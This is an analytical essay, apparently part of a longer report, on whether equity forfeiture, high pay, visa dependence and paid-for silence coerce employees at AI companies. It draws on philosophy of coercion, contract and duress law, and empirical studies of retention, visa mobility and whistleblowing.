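A company's threat to cancel vested equity comes closest to duress among the pressures on AI employees. Very high pay is an inducement on almost every theory of coercion, and so is severance the company had no duty to pay. The prospect of forfeiting unvested equity is usually an inducement too, though a company can turn it into a threat by adding conditions after the grant. The prospect of losing a visa can leave an engineer with no acceptable way to quit even if nobody has threatened her, and philosophers disagree about what to call that.

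### How a threat differs from an offer

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms of the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises the conditions under which Nozick thought one person coerces another. Suppose a company wants a departing engineer to sign a promise not to criticise it. Roughly, it coerces her if all of these are true:

- The company aims to stop her from leaving without signing.
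- It tells her that it will respond to a refusal in a way that would make refusing less attractive than signing.
- She believes it.
- She signs, partly to make that response less likely.

On this account, a threat coerces someone only if they give in to it. OpenAI therefore did not coerce Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign its exit papers in 2024, but it may have coerced colleagues who received the same threat and signed. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, explains that a successful bluff can also coerce, so OpenAI could have coerced people even if, as it says, it never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

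Offers can meet the same conditions. A travel agent who provides a holiday only if the customer pays also makes not paying less attractive. To distinguish threats from offers, Nozick's successors compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, her situation without the proposal. A robber is making a threat because a pedestrian who refuses him gets hurt, when she would normally have kept both her money and her health. The travel agent is making an offer, since a customer who refuses simply goes without the holiday, as she would have anyway.

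Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but what someone expects can differ from what others owe her. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is better than what the slave expects but far worse than what he is entitled to. When the two differ, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

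The same rule can favour the expected baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts Nozick's example of a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands a disagreeable task as well. The dealer has no duty to sell the addict anything, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat. Suppose a company gives an engineer a new equity grant every year, then says the next one depends on her dropping a safety complaint. She may have no right to the grant, but on Nozick's account the company has threatened her.

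### Rights, prevention and overwhelming fear

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies on a moral baseline alone. A proposal is a threat if the person making it would respond to a refusal by leaving the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to accept. What counts as reasonable depends on the demand. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would not make murder reasonable.

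Wertheimer's two requirements have to be independent of each other. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, which defends a similar test, notes that calling a proposal wrongful simply because it compelled someone to agree would make the argument circular. So a $5 million grant doesn't become a threat just because nobody in the engineer's position would turn it down.

Zimmerman objected that a moral test gets the order of explanation wrong. People think coercion is bad because it takes away freedom. He argued that if they had to settle everyone's rights before they could identify coercion, they would already have resolved the real dispute. He kept the expected baseline but held that even a genuine offer is coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible situation and the person making the offer is actively preventing her from having it.

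In Zimmerman's main example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and offers him a terrible job when his only alternative is to starve. Another factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman conceded that both owners exploit the man but held that only the kidnapper coerces him.

Harry Frankfurt (1973) set a much higher bar for coercion because he wanted it to explain why a victim isn't morally responsible. On his account, a threat coerces only if the victim's desire to avoid the penalty is so strong that it moves her whether or not she thinks giving in is reasonable. A researcher who spends a week going through exit papers with a lawyer probably isn't driven by a desire like that. By this standard, none of the five pressures would coerce an employee who weighed her options and gave in deliberately. Few other philosophers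 require this much, and a person held at gunpoint can reason quite well and still be coerced.

### Being forced by nobody in particular

All these accounts require someone to do the coercing, but an engineer can run out of options without being coerced by anyone. Zimmerman credits Frankfurt and G. A. Cohen with the point that natural obstacles can make a person as unfree, for practical purposes, as human ones. If a storm had washed the man onto the island, he would have been equally unable to look for work on the mainland. Zimmerman agrees, but replies that this shows only that the man is unfree, not that anyone on the island coerced him.

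Serena Olsaretti (2004) argues that a person chooses involuntarily if she chooses as she does because she has no acceptable alternative. A robber, an employer or a bad job market could each leave her in that position. An engineer who can't afford to quit but would stay anyway because she loves the work is, by this definition, staying voluntarily.

Nozick disagreed with this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that a worker who must take a job or starve still works voluntarily if everyone whose choices narrowed his options acted within their rights. Olsaretti can call the same worker's choice involuntary without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Her question is often more useful for judging an employee, because a shortage of acceptable options can affect how much blame the employee deserves, regardless of who caused the shortage.

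### The five pressures compared

Applied to an engineer at an AI company, the accounts give these results:

| Pressure | Nozick | Wertheimer | Zimmerman | Olsaretti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to cancel vested equity unless she signs | Coercion, if she signs because of it | Coercion, if she has a right to the equity and no reasonable way to refuse | Coercion, if the loss is large enough | Involuntary, if she signs because losing it would be unacceptable |
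| Loss of unvested equity if she resigns | No coercion under the original terms | No coercion, if the terms are fair | No coercion, unless the company blocks a better option | Usually voluntary |
| Very high pay | No coercion | No coercion | No coercion | Voluntary, if she has other acceptable jobs |
| Loss of her visa | Coercion only if someone uses it as a threat | Coercion only if someone wrongfully uses it as a threat | Coercion only by someone who keeps her dependent | Involuntary, if she stays because leaving the country would be unacceptable |
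| Severance in return for silence | No coercion | No coercion, unless the company already owes it | No coercion, unless the company put her in need to get her signature | Involuntary, if she signs because she can't otherwise pay for essentials |

#### Vested equity

The main disagreement about vested equity is whether it fully belonged to the engineer. If she worked four years for her units, she has a strong moral claim to them. But OpenAI's 2023 agreement allowed the company to cancel them if she didn't sign a general release, so a defender of the company could argue that her right to them was always conditional. On Wertheimer's account, that might mean there was no threat at all. The argument is not very convincing here, because the agreement did not mention silence. The company would have a much better defence if it had told her clearly before she joined that critics would lose their equity.

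Wertheimer would also ask whether she could reasonably have refused. Someone with $50,000 in vested units and $2 million in savings probably could. This is much less clear for someone whose units make up most of what she owns. Kokotajlo refused in that position, which shows that refusal is possible but not that everyone should be expected to refuse.

Zimmerman finds coercion on different grounds. He describes a debtor who has owed money for so long that the lender no longer expects to be repaid. The debtor then offers to repay him if he does a disagreeable task. This is an offer because the lender expected nothing, but Zimmerman calls it coercive because the debtor is keeping him from money he would otherwise have. An engineer who had read the agreement and expected to lose her units would be in a similar position. She would also have had a feasible alternative, since OpenAI could let people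 keep their units without signing, as it agreed to do in May 2024.

This explanation seems to depend on rights after all. An editor asked Zimmerman to compare two people who take a car and offer to return it in exchange for a chore. One is a thief, and the other is the car's rightful owner, taking it back years after the current driver stole it. Zimmerman was sure that the thief's offer was coercive but unsure about the owner's, although the only important difference is who has a right to the car. Similarly, a company that cancels units is taking an engineer's property if the units are already hers, and declining to give her something if they are not.

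#### Unvested equity

An engineer who resigns before her equity vests gets what she and the company expected when she accepted the grant. Nozick's two baselines therefore agree, and the grant is an offer. On Zimmerman's account, the company is merely not giving her the remaining shares and does nothing to stop her from finding a better job. Zimmerman makes a similar point about a woman who pays her cleaner a low wage but does not prevent the cleaner from earning more.

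The answer can change when the company controls the timing. Suppose the engineer has a $4.8 million grant with a one-year cliff, and in month eleven her manager says the company will dismiss her unless she withdraws a safety memo. If she keeps working, $1.2 million of the equity will vest a month later. Compared with what she expected, this is clearly a threat. But if the company may legally dismiss her for almost any reason, Wertheimer would have to find a moral right that the dismissal would violate, such as a right not to lose pay for eleven months of work because she raised a concern.

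One of Zimmerman's examples, taken from Daniel Lyons, supports counting such expectations. A donor who has given to a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and his cause may be just, but he still seems to be coercing the college. If so, a company can coerce an engineer by threatening to withdraw money it was free to withhold.

#### Very high pay

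Nozick, Wertheimer and Zimmerman classify very high pay as an inducement, because an engineer who turns it down is no worse off than before. Joel Feinberg (1986) instead judged proposals largely by how much pressure they put on a person's will, so an extremely tempting offer could count as coercive.

Whether the whole industry pays this well makes little difference. Zimmerman distinguishes between imagining the world without one employer's offer and imagining it without any offer of that type. Without her company's offer, the engineer could probably get similar pay from a rival. She would earn an ordinary software salary if no AI company made such offers, so the industry has added to her options. It would be different if the companies agreed not to hire people who had criticised any of them, because they would be preventing her from getting a job she wanted.

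#### Visas

On Nozick's account, a company that says nothing about an engineer's visa does not coerce her, however afraid she is of losing it. The government's visa rules also put pressure on her, but the government has no particular interest in stopping her from resigning in protest. A manager who uses her green card petition as leverage coerces her if she gives in because of it.

On Zimmerman's account, most visa sponsors are like the factory owner who found the man already on the island, because they did not create the engineer's dependence. A company that deliberately delays her green card application to stop her from leaving is closer to the kidnapper. If the delay comes from a backlog in the company's legal department, the result for her is the same, but it is less clear that the company is coercing her. Zimmerman thought intentions mattered in some cases. In his view, a prosecutor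 coerces a suspect by bringing a weak charge to frighten him into a plea bargain, but not by bringing a provable charge and thinking of the bargain later.

The baseline for a visa also changes with time. When an engineer applies from abroad, permission to work in the United States is an offer that improves her situation. Six years later, losing that permission would leave her much worse off than she expects to be. Whether it would also leave her worse off than she ought to be depends on whether long residence gives a person a moral claim to stay. Theories of coercion cannot settle that dispute about immigration.

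The idea of freedom associated with Philip Pettit describes her position better. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if he never does. An engineer who keeps quiet in meetings because her manager decides when to file her petition is unfree in this sense. Joan McGregor would go further and call it coercion if the company deliberately used its bargaining power over someone who depended on the company to avoid a serious harm. Both accounts fit visa dependence better than a test that looks for explicit threats, but neither shows that the engineer had no acceptable alternative.

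#### Severance for silence

A company makes an offer when it proposes to pay an engineer $50,000 it doesn't owe her in return for a nondisparagement term. The same proposal would be a threat to withhold her own money if her contract already promised her the $50,000. Adding a benefit doesn't remove a threat. If the company offers extra severance but also says she will lose her vested equity if she refuses, refusing still leaves her worse off than she would normally be.

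A recruiter who has just lost her job may sign a severance agreement because she can't pay her rent without the money. Olsaretti would call her choice involuntary even though the company made a genuine offer. For Zimmerman, whether the company coerced her would depend on why it dismissed her. If the reasons were ordinary, it has at most exploited her need. If it dismissed her to make her desperate enough to sign, it has coerced her, because it helped create that need.

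People may still object to such deals because the public loses information about a dangerous technology. That is a reason to ban or limit the deals, but it does not show that the person who took the money acted under duress.

### Does losing expected equity feel like a threat?

An engineer with $3 million in unvested equity may well feel threatened by the possibility of losing it. She has probably counted on it when deciding what house to buy, so losing it won't feel like declining an offer, however duress is defined. But very different kinds of proposal can produce the same feeling.

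In *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, Kiener and Patterson (2026) use two cases from Tom Dougherty to show that the validity of consent doesn't depend only on how much pressure someone is under. In the first, a man tells the owner of a struggling club that unless she lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which will cost her $1,000 in profit. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that will cost her the same amount. She feels the same pressure in both cases, but her consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second, because he is free to spend his evenings elsewhere but has no right to slander her.

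The difference between unvested and vested equity is similar. One engineer may lose $3 million by resigning before her shares vest, and another may lose $3 million by refusing to sign a promise after hers have vested. They could be equally frightened, but the company never promised to pay the first engineer for years she didn't work, while it is threatening to take back what the second has already earned.

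If pressure alone amounted to duress, a rise in the share price could turn an offer into a threat without any change in its terms. The best-paid employees would also tend to be the most coerced, so a company could reduce its staff's responsibility for harm by paying them more, which is hard to believe.

A better version of the reply is that the company encouraged her to rely on the equity. Recruiters often present it as part of annual pay, and she may have turned down a higher salary elsewhere to get it. This gives her a good complaint if the company changes the terms or dismisses her just before a vesting cliff to avoid paying. Her reliance is a much weaker reason to call the original terms a threat, because she knew the equity depended on her staying.

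The hardest case is a worker who resigns shortly before her vesting cliff. If the equity is payment for the months she has already worked, she loses something she has in a sense earned, so her feeling of being threatened has some basis. But if she understood the cliff and had other good offers when she accepted the job, the cliff is still a condition of a bargain she chose.

### What courts count as duress

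Kiener and Patterson describe the usual American test for economic duress, based on section 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law. A person who signed an agreement can cancel it if she shows that the other side made a threat, that the threat was improper and that she had no reasonable alternative.

Under section 176 of the *Restatement*, improper threats include threats to commit a crime or a civil wrong and threats that breach a duty of good faith under an existing contract. When the resulting exchange is unfair, a threat can also be improper if carrying it out would hurt the recipient without significantly benefiting the person who made it. A threat to break a contract isn't always improper. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a mechanic who asks for more money because a replacement part unexpectedly costs three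 times as much.

OpenAI's exit papers could plausibly meet this test. The company had discretion over the wording of the release, and it may have breached its duty of good faith by using that discretion to demand lifelong silence. Kiener and Patterson argue that the central issue is whether the side applying pressure broke the norms for obtaining consent and so lost its claim to enforce the agreement. On that view, the seven-day deadline and the refusals to allow more time for legal advice would count against OpenAI.

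An employee would still have to show that she had no reasonable alternative to signing. She could have refused and sued for her units. That might be reasonable for someone with plenty of savings, but much less so for someone who had to pay a lawyer while most of her wealth was locked up in the units she was suing over.

English courts are more reluctant to find duress when the threatened act is lawful. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Times Travel*, which UKSCBlog's *New Judgment* (2021) summarises. A travel agent that sold almost nothing but one airline's tickets to and from Pakistan was in a dispute with the airline over unpaid commission. The airline cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their contract, as it was entitled to do. To survive, the agent accepted a new contract that gave up its claims to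 the commission, and the court held that the agent was bound by it.

Lord Hodge, for the majority, said that courts had found duress by lawful threats in only two situations. In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or someone close to them. In the other, someone who may owe the victim money uses reprehensible means to make the victim vulnerable and so forces them to give up the claim. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but preferred a different test, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Landmark Decision on the Scope of Economic Duress in English Contract Law* (2021). He would find duress if the stronger side deliberately made the other more vulnerable and demanded that it drop a claim the stronger side knew it had no defence to.

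If OpenAI had a contractual right to cancel an employee's units, she would therefore find it hard to prove duress under English law. Her claim would be much stronger if she could show that cancellation would have broken the contract, because the threat would then be unlawful. Lord Hodge was writing about bargaining between businesses, so a court might have more sympathy for an individual who had a week to decide. Lord Hodge expected courts in the United States to be more open to such claims, because American contract law includes a general duty of good faith.

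An older case dealt more directly with a promise of silence. Officers told a soldier in the SAS, the British special forces, to sign a confidentiality agreement or return to his ordinary unit, and he could not take independent advice. The Privy Council (2003), on appeal from New Zealand, rejected his claim of duress. By analogy, an AI company could probably require confidentiality from anyone joining a sensitive project. The case offers weaker support for a ban on criticism, because an army has a far better reason to protect military secrets than a company has to avoid embarrassment.

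None of this helps an engineer threatened only by her circumstances. Kiener and Patterson cite a 2018 US case about a painting whose owners had sold it under oppressive conditions to secure their safety. The court upheld the sale because the buyer had not caused the duress. An engineer who signs a severance agreement because she has 60 days to find a new visa sponsor would probably be bound by it too. Wertheimer defends this rule on the grounds that people in trouble need to be able to make binding agreements. If the engineer could cancel any promise she made in those 60 days, the company would have little reason to offer her two more months on the payroll in return for one.

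Criminal law is stricter still, because the defendant is asking a court to excuse harm to somebody else. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, requires unlawful force or a threat of it that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) explains that threats to property or reputation don't qualify. So none of the five pressures would meet the test, including deportation, which is normally lawful. Building an AI system is rarely a crime, so the test is useful here mainly as a guide to how much pressure people expect one another to withstand.

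The reasoning behind the duress defence would excuse more people than the rule does. The commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§702-231 Duress*, which follows the Code closely, says that criminal law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. But courts don't excuse bribery on the ground that most people might take a large enough bribe, so it wouldn't establish duress that most engineers would perhaps stay for $3 million. The Code also denies the defence to anyone who recklessly put herself in a situation where coercion was likely, and someone who takes a job knowing that the company threatens its critics is in a similar position.

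Even criminal lawyers have trouble explaining why the source of pressure should matter so much. *Understanding Criminal Law* describes a driver on a mountain road who runs over an injured man. If a gunman forced her to do it, she can plead duress. If her brakes failed and the alternative was to drive off a cliff, she can't, although she had no more choice. An engineer who depends on her visa is in the position of the driver whose brakes failed, which is some reason not to dismiss her excuse just because nobody threatened her.

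### A threat excuses only what it obtains

Nozick's account ties coercion to a particular act, which limits what the threat in OpenAI's exit papers could excuse. Suppose an engineer helped build three generations of models and signed the papers when she left in April 2024. The threat to her equity units may excuse her signature and later silence, but not her earlier work on the models, which she may have done without ever hearing of the clause.

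The excuse doesn't cover everything she did after signing. She could have kept her promise without assuring a friend that the company was safe or encouraging him to work there. The excuse also ended when OpenAI released her from the nondisparagement term. If she stayed quiet after that, she would need another explanation, such as a confidentiality duty or fear that the company would exclude her from a tender offer.

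Nozick asked whether forcing a person to do A also forces him to do B when B and C are the only ways of doing A. The same question arises for an engineer who has to keep a sponsored job to stay in the country. If three other companies would sponsor her, her visa explains why she needs a sponsored job but not why she chose this one. If her own company would let her move to another team, the visa doesn't explain why she stayed on a project she thought was dangerous. A colleague with no other offers and no chance of a transfer has a much better excuse for doing the same work.

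A company could also threaten a worker over the work itself, for example by telling her to finish training a model or lose her vested equity. Duress might then cover the training. But a threat that excuses signing a contract won't necessarily excuse helping to build something that could kill people, as Wertheimer's comparison between signing a contract and committing murder suggests. Zimmerman noticed that people plead duress more easily for a lie than for a killing, and saw two possible explanations. Either only the liar is really coerced, or both are coerced but the killer also has a strong duty to resist.

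Zimmerman preferred the explanation based on a duty to resist, and it seems to fit AI companies better too. It makes more sense to say that a company coerced an engineer, and is responsible for doing so, even though she should have refused. If her duty to resist meant that nobody had coerced her, a company would count as coercing its staff less as it asked them to do more dangerous things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that excusing people who give in to threats makes giving in more reasonable, while holding them responsible can make threats less effective. That is a reason to expect some resistance of AI employees, but resisting could cost them their savings. When the company only wants a signature, contract law can achieve much of the same effect without anyone having to lose their savings. If a court cancels a promise of silence that a company obtained by an improper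 threat, the company gains little from making the threat.

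## Do money and visa status change what employees do?

Unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, mostly by delaying departures until it vests. The evidence that it also keeps people quiet is weaker. Work visas seem to reduce job changes only modestly in the United States, but a worker who can change companies may still be afraid to criticise her current one. Most of this research follows people who might have left for a better job. It shows how strongly equity and visas hold people in general, but AI employees who think their work is dangerous may respond differently.

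### Does unvested equity stop people leaving?

Angela Ahrendts, chief executive of Burberry, announced in 2013 that she was moving to Apple, but stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million equity grant vested. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) mention her in an early draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* and explain why it is hard to tell how common such delays are. A company may defer more pay when it expects rivals to poach its staff, so unvested equity and departures can rise together even if the equity persuades some people to stay. People who don't mind waiting may also choose employers with long vesting periods. These problems may explain why earlier studies had found no link between executives' unvested equity and departures.

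In the published version, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) used an accounting rule to get around this problem. From 2005, US companies had to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. This brought vesting forward by 19 months on average. A departing chief executive could keep another $0.8 million of options, about as much as a normal year's equity pay.

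The companies that did this may have differed from the rest, but their deadline fell in 2005 or 2006 depending on when their financial year ended, which they had fixed long before. Departures rose first at companies with the earlier deadline and a year later at the others, which is hard to explain unless the vesting caused them. Where the share of options released early was one standard deviation higher, the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 5 percent to 21.2 percent. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8 percent to 21.3 percent. The increase was largest among chief executives who would otherwise have waited longest for their options to vest. Outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not leave more often, according to the 2015 draft.

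That is a large effect, although about 79 in 100 chief executives still stayed once the money no longer gave them a reason to. The sum involved, $0.8 million, is about half the stock that OpenAI paid its average employee in 2025, so it is not far from what AI employees have at stake. The people are less comparable, because the chief executive of a listed company can often afford to retire, while a 28-year-old engineer with student debt may not be able to afford a year off. Strictly, the estimate also applies only to companies whose decision depended on the deadline, as the authors acknowledge.

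Ordinary employees respond too, but less strongly. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) examined US companies that had made large option grants to staff well below the top. Its data covered 1994 to 2005, according to *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a literature review for a Swedish government agency. In the three years after a grant, annual departures fell by about 2 percent of the workforce. At a company of 1,000 people where 200 normally leave each year, about 180 would leave instead.

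Most of those people left later. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, departures rose enough to reverse 87 percent of the earlier fall. The company in the example would keep 60 extra people over three years and then lose about 52 more than usual in the fourth. Departures had fallen only when the stock market had done well since the grant. Options are worth little after the share price drops, so this is good evidence that people were staying for the money. The data cover whole workplaces, though, so they can't show which individuals stayed for their options.

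*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses records on individual employees at what Chen describes as Chinese companies listed in the United States. Option holders' quitting rate rose by 88 to 239 percent shortly after vesting, to roughly two to three times its usual level. The options delayed departures by an estimated three to five months. The increase appeared only among people who left voluntarily, so it was not caused by companies waiting until vesting to dismiss employees.

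A delay of a few months matters to an engineer who thinks she is helping to build something dangerous, because she keeps contributing while she waits. Her wait may also be longer than these studies suggest, since they mostly measure what happens when a large batch of options vests. AI companies often vest equity monthly and add new grants before the old ones run out, so leaving may always mean giving up unvested equity. A series of short delays could then keep her there for years. This is a prediction from the research that none of these studies tested.

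Companies deliberately use equity to retain staff. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) examined US states that adopted a legal doctrine making it harder for staff to take knowledge to rivals. Affected companies responded by cutting option grants to executives and ordinary employees, and increased them if the state later dropped the doctrine. California voids nearly all noncompetes, so AI companies there have an unusually strong reason to use equity to keep staff.

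Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley employers illegally agreed not to hire one another's workers, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2015, as Aldatmaz and colleagues recount. An engineer with an equity grant can still accept a better offer if she is willing to give up her unvested equity. The agreement kept the companies from making such offers, so it was much worse on Zimmerman's account of coercion.

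### Does equity keep people quiet?

Shares can give an employee a reason to stay silent even after they vest, because a scandal may cut their value. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect at US companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), they compared 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011 with every company in a large database of executive pay that had not faced such an accusation.

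The accused companies gave ordinary staff more options while the misreporting was going on, as figures collected by the lawyer Cydney Posner (2016) show:

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Never accused | 1.62% |

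The more important comparison is among the accused companies. Those where an employee blew the whistle had granted options worth 1.37 percent of their stock during the misreporting, while those where nobody did had granted 2.44 percent, or 78 percent more. (Both figures are below the 2.49 percent average in the table, so they must have a somewhat different basis.) What employees already held differed by almost the same proportion, at 3.47 percent of the stock in companies with a whistleblower and 6.14 percent in those without.

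A co-author of the paper told the Wall Street Journal that "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." The numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A fast-growing company may give out many options and also be under pressure to exaggerate its profits, without anyone intending to buy silence. Its employees may also trust management more, or understand less about what the finance department is doing. The paper calls its evidence "circumstantial" because the researchers could not observe why anyone spoke or kept quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and found the results puzzling in several respects.

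The sample also includes only companies that were eventually caught, which could hide part of the effect. If options kept employees so quiet that a company's fraud never came out, that company is either in the comparison group or missing from the data.

Those employees also had less to gain from speaking than a whistleblower might today. The SEC's current reward programme began in August 2011, near the end of the period. Posner explains that it pays eligible whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties the agency collects. An AI employee who reports that her company misled investors could receive a large sum. One who reports a danger that breaks no securities law would get nothing from the programme to offset the equity she risks losing.

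Accounting fraud is also a special case, because false profits inflate the share price and exposing them almost always brings it down. A warning that AI might kill everyone doesn't obviously have that effect. Evan Hubinger made such a warning publicly while working at Anthropic in September 2026, and two months later, on their first day of trading, the company's shares closed well above their offer price. A report that the company had hidden a failed safety test would be much closer to fraud and could be expensive for everyone holding its stock. If the study does apply to AI companies, equity probably discourages staff from exposing specific misconduct more than from discussing the general danger.

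### Do visas stop people changing jobs?

Critics of US work visas sometimes compare the workers to indentured servants. Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2014), in *Inter-Firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, tested that claim with payroll records from six large Indian IT companies operating in the United States. The records cover about 70,000 people who started between 2003 and 2011, nearly all of them on temporary visas.

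The most useful group is the 7,779 workers who started early enough to be followed for six years, the normal limit of an H-1B. Of these, 36 percent moved to another US employer, 50 percent returned to India and about 14 percent stayed at the company. Lower-paid workers were more likely to move, and 10 percent lower pay was associated with roughly 9 percent more quitting. Moves were common in the first two years, fell in the third and rose again in the fourth. The paper suggests that some people waited for the company to renew their visa before leaving, much as others wait for a vesting date.

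These workers were clearly not stuck, but unlike AI employees, they seldom had employers who sponsored them for green cards. In 2008 the ten largest outsourcing companies sponsored 6 people for permanent residence for every 100 they sponsored for an H-1B, compared with 64 at technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Someone whose employer has never started a green card application has no application to lose by leaving. The study also didn't compare these workers with US workers in the same industry, and its evidence that people had found another US job was that they left the company without returning to India.

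Hunt and Xie (2019), in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, used a national survey of college graduates to compare temporary work visa holders with natives. Visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as natives with similar characteristics, but their rate jumped when they received permanent residence, which suggests that some had been waiting to move. Hunt and Xie estimate that having a green card application pending reduced visa holders' mobility by about 20 percent, for example from ten in a hundred changing jobs each year to eight.

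A visa may reduce job changes even if its holders change jobs as often as native workers. People who have moved abroad for a job may be more willing than most to move again, so without the restriction they might change jobs more often than natives. The jump in job changes when workers get a green card is better evidence of the visa's effect, because it compares the same workers before and after.

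An average of 20 percent also combines people with short and long waits. Those born in India and China usually wait longest, and in October 2005 the green card system unexpectedly made it harder for them to switch jobs. Using LinkedIn career histories, Gupta (2022) found in *Labor Mobility, Entrepreneurship, & Firm Monopsony* that they moved between companies less often afterwards. Because the change was sudden and affected some nationalities more than others, this is fairly strong evidence that the rules themselves keep people from changing jobs.

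Researchers followed about 200,000 temporary foreign workers in Canada between 2004 and 2014. Many faced a tighter restriction, a permit that tied them to one employer. Getting permanent residence raised the workers' chance of moving straight to another job by 21.7 percentage points over the next three years, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Earnings rose by 12 percent for low-skilled workers but only 1.6 percent for high-skilled ones. A restricted visa may therefore reduce an engineer's pay only slightly while still limiting where she can work.

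How often visa holders change employers depends on demand for workers as well as the law. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours freer immigration, counted a record 123,888 approved changes of employer by H-1B workers in 2022 but only 63,865 in 2024. In Depew and colleagues' data, moves to other US employers fell during the Great Recession, while returns to India rose. Strong AI engineers have had plenty of offers lately, so most of them can probably move more easily than the average H-1B worker, though recruiters and office staff at AI companies may not be able to.

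All these studies measure whether people changed jobs, not whether they spoke up. An engineer who keeps quiet for three years because she fears losing her visa, then moves to a rival, counts as mobile. The modest effects on job changes therefore don't rule out a large effect on internal objections, which carry a risk of sudden dismissal.

Events at Twitter came closer to a test of how visa holders behave when they have no time to plan. In November 2022 its new owner, Elon Musk, gave staff until the next day to commit to "extremely hardcore" work or leave with three months' severance. Press reports described visa holders who felt they had to stay. The reports are plausible, because these workers were in a much worse position than someone who can look for a sponsor while still employed. But we can't tell from individual accounts how much more often visa holders stayed than citizens did, and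 some may have stayed because they liked the job. The choice was also mainly about working conditions, and someone who would accept long hours to keep a visa might still refuse to do something she thought was wrong.

### Does high pay change how people judge the work?

Money might also affect what people believe. An engineer earning millions could come to think that her work is safe because deciding otherwise might mean giving up that money. Research ethicists have a similar worry about paying people to join medical studies. They call a payment an undue inducement if it is so attractive that people take risks against their better judgement.

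In 2021, Halpern and colleagues tested whether payment acts as an undue inducement, which they defined as weakening the link between how risky people think a study is and whether they join. They randomly varied how much they offered people to join two real medical studies, one on quitting smoking and one on walking. Money increased enrolment in the smoking study but made no clear difference in the walking study, where 45.4 percent agreed to take part for nothing, 48.1 percent for $100 and 43.0 percent for $300. The researchers found no undue inducement in either study, and the larger payments had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks or how serious they thought those risks were.

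According to the medical news site MDedge, critics replied that bioethicists disagree about what undue inducement is, so the trials may have missed some of what worries them. Halpern accepted that his study had not answered every question but said that a little data is more valuable than a lot of conjecture.

The result is a reason not to assume that anyone who takes money has stopped thinking clearly, but it is weak evidence about AI pay. A few hundred dollars is a tiny fraction of $3 million in unvested equity, and the volunteers were judging a risk to themselves. An AI engineer is judging a risk mostly to other people, over several years, among colleagues who share her financial interest in believing that the work is safe, so she has far more opportunity to talk herself into that belief.

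High pay can also change who takes the job. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) combined surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative records. Work that people regard as immoral paid more, and the experiments indicated that the immorality itself was part of the reason. People more willing to act immorally were also more likely to end up in such work.

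Suppose ten engineers get offers from an AI company and four of them think its work is wrong. The pay persuades two of those four, and the other two decline the offer. The company now has eight engineers, only two of whom are working against their own moral judgement, so an outsider who assumed that money had bought the consent of all eight would be wrong about six of them. Very high AI salaries are not in themselves evidence that the work is immoral, because companies would compete for such scarce skills whatever people thought of the work.

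Chen's review describes an experiment in which optimistic people were more likely to choose pay linked to a share price over a fixed wage of the same expected value. An AI company that pays largely in stock may therefore attract people who already think it will succeed. They may also hold the most equity, which would make it hard to tell whether their financial stake or their confidence keeps them from objecting.

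Several studies in the review found that ordinary employees value their options above what standard pricing formulas give. An engineer may therefore feel she has more to lose by leaving than a financial adviser would calculate. In deciding whether to resign, she acts on what she expects her equity to be worth, whether her optimism proves wrong or, as it did for Anthropic's early employees, right.

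### What have AI employees done?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors, and the sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company collapsed, so anyone with shares to sell had a strong financial reason to sign.

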